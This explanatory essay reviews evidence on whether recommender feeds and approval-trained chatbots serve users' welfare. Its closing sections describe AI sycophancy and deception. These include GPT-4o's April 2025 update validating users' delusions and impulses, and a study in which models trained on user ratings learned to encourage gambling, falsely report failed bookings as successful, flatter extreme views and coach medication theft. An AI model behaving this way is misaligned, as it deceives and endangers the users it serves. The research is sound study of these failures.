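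After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after a correction for the many outcomes the study examined.

These are small effects. Leaving Facebook would move a user from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The improvement from leaving Facebook was about 22% as large, and the improvement from leaving Instagram about 15% as large (our arithmetic).

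The effects may be larger for some groups than the averages suggest. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations, while leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 more than younger ones. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons, so the results are better treated as hypotheses to test. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw an invitation completed the study, and those willing to leave for $25 a week may be the people who lose least by leaving. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

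Some participants also let the researchers track which apps they used. People who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it but only nine minutes less on their phones overall. People who left Instagram saved 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps. The study therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. A small effect could mean that Instagram does little harm, or that it does about as much harm as its substitutes.

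A deactivation study also can't show whether a platform's ranking is good for people. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed along with friends' posts, groups, event invitations and advertisements, so the study measures the effect of the whole product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform would be worth 5 to its users with a chronological feed but is worth only 2 because it ranks for engagement. People who deactivate lose 2, so researchers would correctly conclude that the platform is good for them, but they wouldn't learn that changing the ranking would raise the benefit to 5. A platform could also be bad for people even with the best possible ranking.

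Netflix has studied the effect of its ranking alone, but it measured engagement, not welfare. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million American users. They estimate that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix used the type of algorithm it had ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended whatever is most popular, and by 16% if it recommended at random. Netflix treats engagement and variety of viewing as good predictors of long-term satisfaction and of whether people keep subscribing. Even so, Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users. To find that out, a researcher would have to randomly assign people different rankings and then measure their welfare.

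### Inferring value from behaviour

Experiments and surveys reach few users, so companies try to infer from ordinary behaviour what a person would have said if asked. YouTube, for example, uses a model that predicts users' survey answers.

Milli and colleagues developed another method at Twitter and tried it on notifications that recommend tweets. They treated whether a user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable. They then chose an "anchor", an action whose meaning they could be fairly sure of. Their anchor was pressing the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody does on a notification they value. They inferred what other actions indicate about value from how often those actions occur together with the anchor.

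As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the company estimates that people press the button on 10% of the notifications they don't value. Users watch the video in 400 notifications and press the button on 14 of these. If those 14 are 10% of the notifications they didn't value, there were 140 such notifications, and users valued the other 260, or 65%. But people have to open a notification before they can watch its video, and those who have opened one may be more willing to judge it. If they press the button on 20% of the opened notifications they don't value, the 14 presses imply only 70 unvalued notifications, and users valued about 83%.

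Milli and colleagues ran into this issue. They assumed that users value half of all notifications, but their first realistic model implied that users value only 25% of those whose video they watch and 57% of those they reply to. Watching a video therefore looked like a sign of dislike. When the researchers accounted for people's tendency to open a notification before pressing the button, the figures rose to 77% and 93%.

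The second set of figures is more believable, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy, since Milli and colleagues revised the model because the first set looked wrong. The method also needs an estimate of how often people open notifications they value. To get one, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They warn that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, this comparison would count the extra clicks as extra value. They suggest checking the results against surveys in which users say what they value, but they didn't do so.

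Anwar and colleagues instead use the difference between what people choose and how they rate it afterwards. In their model, each item has some enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect choices and ratings, but in different proportions:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

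The user picks the available option with the highest choice score. The key assumption is that f is greater than c, since people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Here is an example of our own with c = 0.3 and f = 0.8:

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Clip | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

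The user picks the clip but would rate the documentary higher. With both scores and both weights, a platform could solve the two equations for each item's enrichment. If it used ratings alone, it would get the order right but overrate the clip, at 4.0 instead of 3. In practice, the platform observes only which option people choose, and it has to estimate the weights too.

The model also includes whatever else the user could be doing. If a student would otherwise be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be nothing. If she would otherwise be scrolling through something worse, the platform should offer an item tempting enough to compete. Anwar and colleagues report that their method did better than methods that ignore temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. But film ratings aren't enough to confirm that people were better off, and the method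 fails if people rate as impulsively as they choose.

A third approach looks at whether people come back. Researchers at Meta, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that a tempting session makes people more likely to return for a short while, whereas a useful session does so for much longer. Each session then adds to the rate of later visits as follows:

extra visits per day, t days later = a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

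Here a₁ is the total number of extra visits that impulse produces and b₁ is the rate at which that effect fades. a₂ and b₂ are the same quantities for usefulness, with b₂ smaller than b₁. Suppose each effect produces 0.4 extra visits in total, but impulse fades at a rate of 2 per day and usefulness at 0.1. Impulse then accounts for about 94% of the extra visits in the first six hours, while usefulness accounts for more than 99% of those still to come after three days (our arithmetic). With these numbers, the signal that Meta's chatbot classifier learned to predict, a return within six hours, would reflect impulse almost entirely.

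Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a platform can separate the two effects using only the timing of visits and what people saw. They tested this on artificial data generated from their own model, which shows that the method works if the model is right. They acknowledge leaving out long-term addiction. This is a large omission because the method would count a habit that lasts for months as usefulness, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found evidence that use today raises use weeks later.

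People may also enjoy what an app recommends and still wish they had done something else. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, study this for apps that suggest places to go, such as restaurants and museums, where a disappointed user can't recover the time and money spent. They define welfare as enjoyment minus the cost of travel and test two filters. One allows a recommendation only if the outing is likely enough to be worth the trip. The other sets a limit on the user's expected regret, which is how much better the best alternative would have been.

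The researchers tested the filters on 250 simulated travellers in a simulated city, because nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced without the recommendation. Ordinary rankings left 39.7% of travellers worse off than their own choice would have, and 43.8% better off. With the regret filter, 31.3% were worse off and 51.8% were better off. Even a recommender with perfect information about everyone's tastes left 27.8% worse off, partly because it didn't account for traffic or what people would have chosen for themselves. These percentages are weak evidence about real apps, since they depend on how the researchers designed the simulated travellers. But the ordinary rankings raised average welfare while harming nearly as many travellers as they helped, which a company that looked only at the average would have missed.

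### Predicting long-term welfare from short-term signs

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. For example, a doctor might judge a heart drug by its effect on blood pressure. A company might find that people who spend more hours on its app this month tend to report higher well-being next year, and then judge new features by their effect on hours spent.

This can go wrong even if the correlation is perfect. Take three users who each spend some hours a week on an app out of interest and others out of compulsion, and let welfare be the interested hours minus the compulsive ones. A has two interested hours and one compulsive hour, B has four and two, and C has six and three. The company then adds autoplay, which gives everyone two more compulsive hours:

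| User | Hours before | Welfare before | Hours after | Welfare after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 11 | 1 |

Before the change, each user's welfare is exactly a third of their hours. A company that relied on this would predict that two more hours raise each user's welfare by 0.67, but everyone's welfare falls by 2. Checking the correlation again after the launch wouldn't expose the mistake, because hours and welfare are still perfectly correlated among users of the new version.

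Hours of use correlate with welfare because people who are more interested in the app use it more. Autoplay raises hours without raising interest, which makes this an example of causal Goodhart. A surrogate is reliable for a given change if the change affects welfare only through the surrogate, and if the surrogate affects welfare as strongly as the company's data suggest. Nobody can confirm this from data on how users differ, so the company has to check past experiments that measured both the surrogate and welfare, to see whether the changes that raised the surrogate also raised welfare later.

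A surrogate that has proved reliable for one kind of change may be less reliable for another. Google found this when it applied its model of long-term ad effects to user interface changes. A company has little past evidence about its most novel features, so it needs at least a few experiments that run long enough to measure welfare itself.

### When the welfare measure becomes a target

Once a company starts to optimise a good measure of welfare, the measure becomes a proxy metric and can fail in all the ways watch time can. Staff may learn that people give higher marks just after a funny clip and move the survey to that point. A recommender trained on predicted survey answers will favour items whose predictions are too high. Average satisfaction can also rise without anyone gaining. In the earlier example, if all 100 discontented users quit, measured satisfaction rises from 50% to 100%.

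Milli and colleagues recommend checks from the standard handbook on educational and psychological testing, some of which would catch such problems. One is to ask people why they acted as they did. Twitter users, for example, sometimes marked a tweet as a favourite to bookmark it or to end a conversation, so Milli and colleagues did not use favourites as their anchor. Another is to ask whether the recorded behaviour could capture value at all, which is doubtful if a platform records only clicks. They also advise watching what happens once the measure is in use, and revising it if more people complain or leave. This last check can miss problems, since people who have formed a habit may do neither.

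A company can also repeat its original measurements after it has begun to optimise. It could survey people about the items with the highest predicted scores, where errors tend to be most common, and contact people who have stopped using the product. It could also withhold the optimised version from some users for a long period and compare their sleep, mood and considered opinion of the product with everyone else's. If the optimised measure keeps rising while the other measures stay flat or fall, it no longer tracks welfare. The comparison remains useful only if the company doesn't reward anyone for raising those other measures.

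## Do feeds ranked for engagement leave users worse off?

Researchers must change only a feed's ranking rule to learn whether ranking it for engagement harms people. Deactivation studies don't do this. Researchers usually compare the engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows.

### Twitter's ranking and the tweets people wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed over two weeks in February 2023. The 806 participants, all in the United States, installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants read all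 these tweets in random order and reported what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the tweet expressed hostility towards a political out-group and how it affected their view of each side.

Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The chronological feed shows how much anger comes from the accounts a user follows, and the difference between it and the engagement-ranked feed shows how much the ranking adds.

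| Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger that authors expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
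| Readers want such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers want such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger were normally distributed, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a random tweet from the engagement ranking is angrier than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. A difference of 0.27 would mean that it makes the reader angrier about 58% of the time (our arithmetic).

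Readers shown the engagement ranking felt more of all four emotions in Milli and colleagues' survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected the ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms test for whatever brings people back.

Participants slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-ranked feed, so the audit doesn't show that the ranking gave them a worse feed overall. For political tweets, however, they preferred those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Ranking political tweets based on people's behaviour therefore produced a different selection from the one they said they wanted.

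The researchers also built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. This timeline contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking and made readers happier, but it did this almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' feelings about the two sides were not significantly different from those under the engagement ranking. Ranking by stated preference may therefore give people a more pleasant feed that is also more one-sided. That would harm a democracy more than the reader, who sees the tweets they wanted.

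There were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so few may have been civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

The audit covers one moment in each person's feed, so it can't show whether the anger lasts. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they had to stop and judge every tweet, which people don't normally do while scrolling.

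### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts by how likely they were to start "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more value from it. He cited research suggesting that talking with people one cares about is better for well-being than passively watching videos. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that, according to leaked internal documents, Facebook had also made the change because people were commenting and posting less.

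According to the newspaper, Facebook's point system gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5 points, and a substantial comment, message or reshare 30 points. An angry comment earned as many points as a kind one before multipliers adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected.

Facebook's data scientists wrote in internal memos that ranking feeds for engagement had unhealthy side effects on political content and news. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had started posting more attacks because attacks now did better. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

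Staff proposed several fixes. In spring 2020, Facebook stopped giving extra weight to posts about civic and health topics that its models expected to spread through long chains of reshares. According to the documents, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other topics if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, by then the company's main metric. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had also cut the weight of the "angry" reaction in steps, from the equivalent of five likes in 2017 to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were no less active on Facebook.

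Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. One of its engineering executives said that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system and that the company had a team to deal with this.

The documents came from a former employee who was critical of the company, and they don't include a randomised comparison of how users felt before and after the change. The parties' accounts are self-reports. This material is still useful evidence of how producers respond to a ranking, and it fits the Immorlica model, in which producers add whatever tricks the formula rewards. It also shows that the company chose a proxy it had some reason to think was closer to welfare, then protected it when its own staff reported problems.

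### Turning the ranking off and on

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Around 40,000 volunteers took part, according to a news report (*Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds*, 2023).

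People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The change had no significant effect on political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

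Meta and its academic partners ran two related experiments at the same time. One removed reshared posts, which Facebook's 2018 formula had favoured, and the other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. According to Cunningham (2023), neither detectably changed affective polarisation, but removing reshares reduced people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that turning off a ranking algorithm might not reverse its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they ran an experiment on X without the company's involvement, paying 4,965 active American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers assigned feeds at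 random within each group, so they could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, by 0.14 standard deviations on an index of engagement. Their political opinions also moved to the right. They gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime (0.11 standard deviations), were more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.08), and took a more pro-Kremlin view of the war in Ukraine (0.12). These shifts in opinion seem to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no significant change in any of these attitudes, or in engagement. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or well-being.

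Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. People who switched to it began following conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still contained many of the same posts. The researchers accept that people who had actively chosen a chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways they couldn't measure.

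This is some of the best evidence that a deployed ranking can change what people think, but it's unclear whether it is evidence about ranking for engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so X was promoting popular posts. But the researchers note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and they can't tell how much of the shift to the right came from optimising engagement. It is also debatable whether a change of opinion makes anyone worse off, as it is when a recommender changes someone's taste in music.

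### Changing which posts come first

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed only the position of hostile political posts on X. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment.

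In one experiment, 1,256 participants used X through a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. The first three days served as a baseline. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their normal feeds. Almost three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

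| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Feelings of calm and excitement didn't change. When the researchers asked people after the experiment how social media had made them feel over the past week, the differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant. They also detected no effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts.

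This result weakens the case that engagement ranking directly promotes hostile posts. If hostile posts strongly raised engagement, removing nine-tenths of them should have reduced it noticeably. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking may therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general. But the study was too small to rule out a modest effect on engagement, and the Twitter audit did find more hostility under the engagement ranking.

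Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They ran the experiment from September 2024 to February 2025 and analysed 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 saw their normal feeds. Two rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of those two also moved down posts containing insults or moral outrage. Another inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varying politics. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable and the other with posts that contradict stereotypes about the parties.

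Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as it has widened every two and a half years in the United States. The study had ten planned main outcomes. If there were no real effects, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about 40% of the time (our arithmetic), so the finding would be weak on its own. It is more convincing because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size.

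People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase suggests that X's ranking was not even maximising time spent on the site, at least on desktop computers, where the experiment ran. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

The alternative rankings also made people's experience of social media slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. The decline came mainly from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. The ranking that moved compassionate posts up and outrage down reduced polarisation without a significant decline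 in experience. So engagement ranking shows people some things they value, and a replacement chosen for its social benefits can remove them.

### What personalised ranking does for viewers

The clearest evidence that ranking helps users comes from Netflix, where people choose among professionally made films and programmes. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during that time.

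The improved recommender suggested fewer of the biggest hits and more moderately popular titles. It raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. People also watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) on the day they started them, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. These small gains came from only two months of routine work on a system that Netflix has been improving for two decades.

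The average title didn't get better. The share of plays that lasted half an hour fell slightly, as did the share that earned a thumbs-up. Aridor and colleagues think the extra plays may have been of more marginal titles, which people wouldn't otherwise have watched. They couldn't establish whether the recommender also led people to swap titles they would have watched anyway for better ones.

In their model, more viewing needn't mean more welfare, because recommending a title adds a bonus to its appeal at the moment of choice. Suppose going to bed is worth 2.5 to a viewer, a thriller is worth 2, and the bonus is 1 (the numbers are our own). Without a recommendation, the viewer goes to bed. With one, the thriller's appeal rises to 3, so the viewer watches it and ends up 0.5 worse off. If Netflix instead recommends a film worth 4 that the viewer would never have found, the viewer gains 1.5.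 Netflix records one extra play in both cases.

Zielnicki and colleagues give some reason to think that finding suitable titles matters more than merely displaying them. They compared how likely people are to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arises because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already inclined to watch them, 42% because it picks people on whom a recommendation has an especially large effect, and only 7% because of the effect that displaying the title would have on anyone. A service that helps people find things they like would be expected to produce this pattern, but a person who struggles to resist a certain kind of programme would also respond strongly to a recommendation, so the result doesn't settle whether recommendations leave users better off. Zielnicki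 and colleagues say that higher retention should reflect greater welfare, but that its implications depend on why recommendations work, which their model doesn't identify.

All the researchers on the 60-day experiment worked for Netflix. The results of both studies also may not apply to social media, where the ranking determines which strangers' posts people see and anyone can write posts to suit the ranking.

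### How large is the harm to the people using the feed?

Most of these experiments were designed to study politics, and polarisation is mainly a harm to society. There is much less evidence that engagement ranking makes users themselves feel worse. The best-supported harm is that hostile political posts make people angrier and sadder while they scroll, by about 4 or 5 points out of 100. This finding applies to Americans who used X during an election campaign and whose feeds were about one-third political. People who mostly see cookery videos would presumably be affected much less.

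There is no good evidence so far that ranking feeds for engagement lowers people's general well-being. Gauthier and colleagues' results imply that turning X's algorithm off for seven weeks improved well-being by at most about 0.03 standard deviations, while turning it on may have lowered it by as much as 0.10 (our arithmetic, from their estimates and p-values). Leaving Facebook for several weeks raised an index of emotional well-being by 0.06, though the two studies measured well-being differently. So turning the algorithm off is unlikely to have a large benefit, but the experiment can't rule out that turning it on lowers well-being by more than leaving Facebook raises it.

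Averages could also hide serious harm to a small share of users. If a ranking lowered the well-being of 2% of users by one standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which none of these experiments could reliably detect.

### Why tests on single users may miss effects on a network

Cunningham argues that the Meta experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation in the United States. Some commentators have instead taken them to show that feeds have little effect on society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes the argument that they "rule out" moderate or larger effects on outcomes such as polarisation. The experiments could detect effects of about 0.03 standard deviations, while American affective polarisation has risen by about 1.1 standard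 deviations over 40 years. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027, which the Meta experiments could not have detected reliably, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

The Meta experiments changed each participant's feed but not those of their friends and relatives. They surveyed people after about six weeks on average and took place after Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6, which is more than half of the 40-year rise.

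A new ranking can have a larger effect when everyone gets it than when one person does, partly because people pass on what they see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ranking removes ten hostile posts a week from someone's feed, and that people write one fewer hostile post for every two they stop seeing. If only one person gets the ranking, they see ten fewer hostile posts. If everyone gets it, each person sees another five fewer because others write less, then another 2.5 fewer, and so on, for a total of 20. An experiment on single users would therefore show half the effect. Stray and colleagues cite research in which less polarised users went on to like and share less polarising content, so such feedback is plausible, though nobody has measured its strength.

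Content producers also respond to ranking changes, but only when a change reaches much of their audience. A Polish political party has no reason to change its posts because a few thousand Americans have joined an experiment. Munger makes this point about the Meta studies, which could not change the platform's history or its effects on producers. People in the chronological group were still reading posts by producers who had spent years learning what the engagement ranking rewards. If those producers had become angrier as a result, both groups would have seen the anger, and comparing them would not have revealed the change.

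These arguments show that the total effect could be large, but not that it is. Cunningham himself doubts that social media explains most of the rise in American polarisation. The rise began about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it was largest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries with the same platforms have seen no similar trend. Some network effects would also count against a chronological feed. If everyone had one, the accounts that posted most often would take up the most space, so producers would have a reason to flood it with posts.

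To measure such effects directly, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, such as all users in randomly chosen cities, and keep the new ranking in place long enough for producers to adapt. Local newspapers and politicians would then have a reason to change what they post, though national ones still might not.

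## What happens when chatbots are trained on users' approval?

Training a chatbot to win users' approval changes what it writes, and can change it differently for each user. The chatbot writes every answer for the person asking, and may draw on what that person said in earlier conversations. It can tell a man in seconds that his invention is brilliant, whereas a recommender can show him that praise only if somebody has already posted it.

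Outsiders are less likely to notice and object to a misleading chatbot answer than a misleading post on a social network, because usually only the user sees the answer. But chatbots are easier to study in one respect. The answers one person gets depend very little on what other people are reading, so experiments on individual users miss less of the effect.

### How approval gets into a chatbot

Users' approval can shape a chatbot during training and again when the company decides which version to release. In training, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can become one of the reward signals. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that users supply these ratings for free, whereas companies must pay annotators. They add that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer,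 so it can only learn what pleases annotators on average, but a user's messages reveal a good deal about the user, so a model can learn what pleases that kind of person.

As with posts in a feed, the weights can decide which answer scores higher. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward and accuracy the rest, the frank answer wins by 8.2 to 7.4. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.8 to 7.4, so training favours flattery even though the company may still value accuracy more than approval.

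A company can also favour flattery when it chooses between finished versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They describe how the company came to track return visits. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023. Some colleagues, who were used to judging their work by whether it impressed people, asked why it would matter if anyone used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

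People often return to a chatbot because it is useful, but they may also return because it flatters them. A company that releases the version with the highest return rate may therefore be selecting for flattery.

### OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it in about a year. Staff typically test many small changes separately, then combine them into an update. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and one of the changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

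Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

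The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported, including the model's praise for someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

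OpenAI promised to test future models for sycophancy and to treat it as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. According to Georgetown Law, as of July 2025 the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

### What employees told the New York Times

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version in the A/B test, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI doesn't report the usage data for this update in its own account.

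A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem, unless the company didn't count these discussions as part of the testing. Both accounts agree that the company overruled the people who had doubts because the numbers were good.

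The two accounts also differ on the cause. OpenAI's statement attributes the problem to several changes, while the newspaper reports that staff who examined HH found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. GG was less sycophantic than HH, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. If the thumbs-up signal was new in April, it can't explain GG's sycophancy. Other parts of training, such as the judgements of paid annotators, may have contributed, and so may the earlier practice of choosing versions that people returned to. Williams and colleagues note that researchers don't know how much sycophancy comes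 from training on feedback and how much from the text that models learn from beforehand.

The episode is good evidence that approval and return rates can be higher for a version that the company soon considers harmful. It doesn't show how much of the harm came from the ratings, since nobody outside OpenAI has compared two versions that differ only in that signal. It also isn't clear that most users disliked HH, because the complaints came from the most vocal users and the test group had preferred it. Some people may have enjoyed each flattering answer and only become annoyed after a few days, when they noticed the pattern and it was too late for their ratings of single answers to reflect it.

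### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on users' ratings and nothing else. It would have been costly and ethically doubtful to do this with real people, so they used language models to play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, and repeated the following steps:

1. The chatbot responds to users in a large number of situations, written in advance by another model.
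2. A model playing the user rates each of the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers like the first group and less likely to produce answers like the second.

They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
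|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for a ticket or table, which fails without the user seeing the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that users more often go ahead |
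| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards asks whether she could take medication from work and sell it. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and tells her how to avoid getting caught. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the original.

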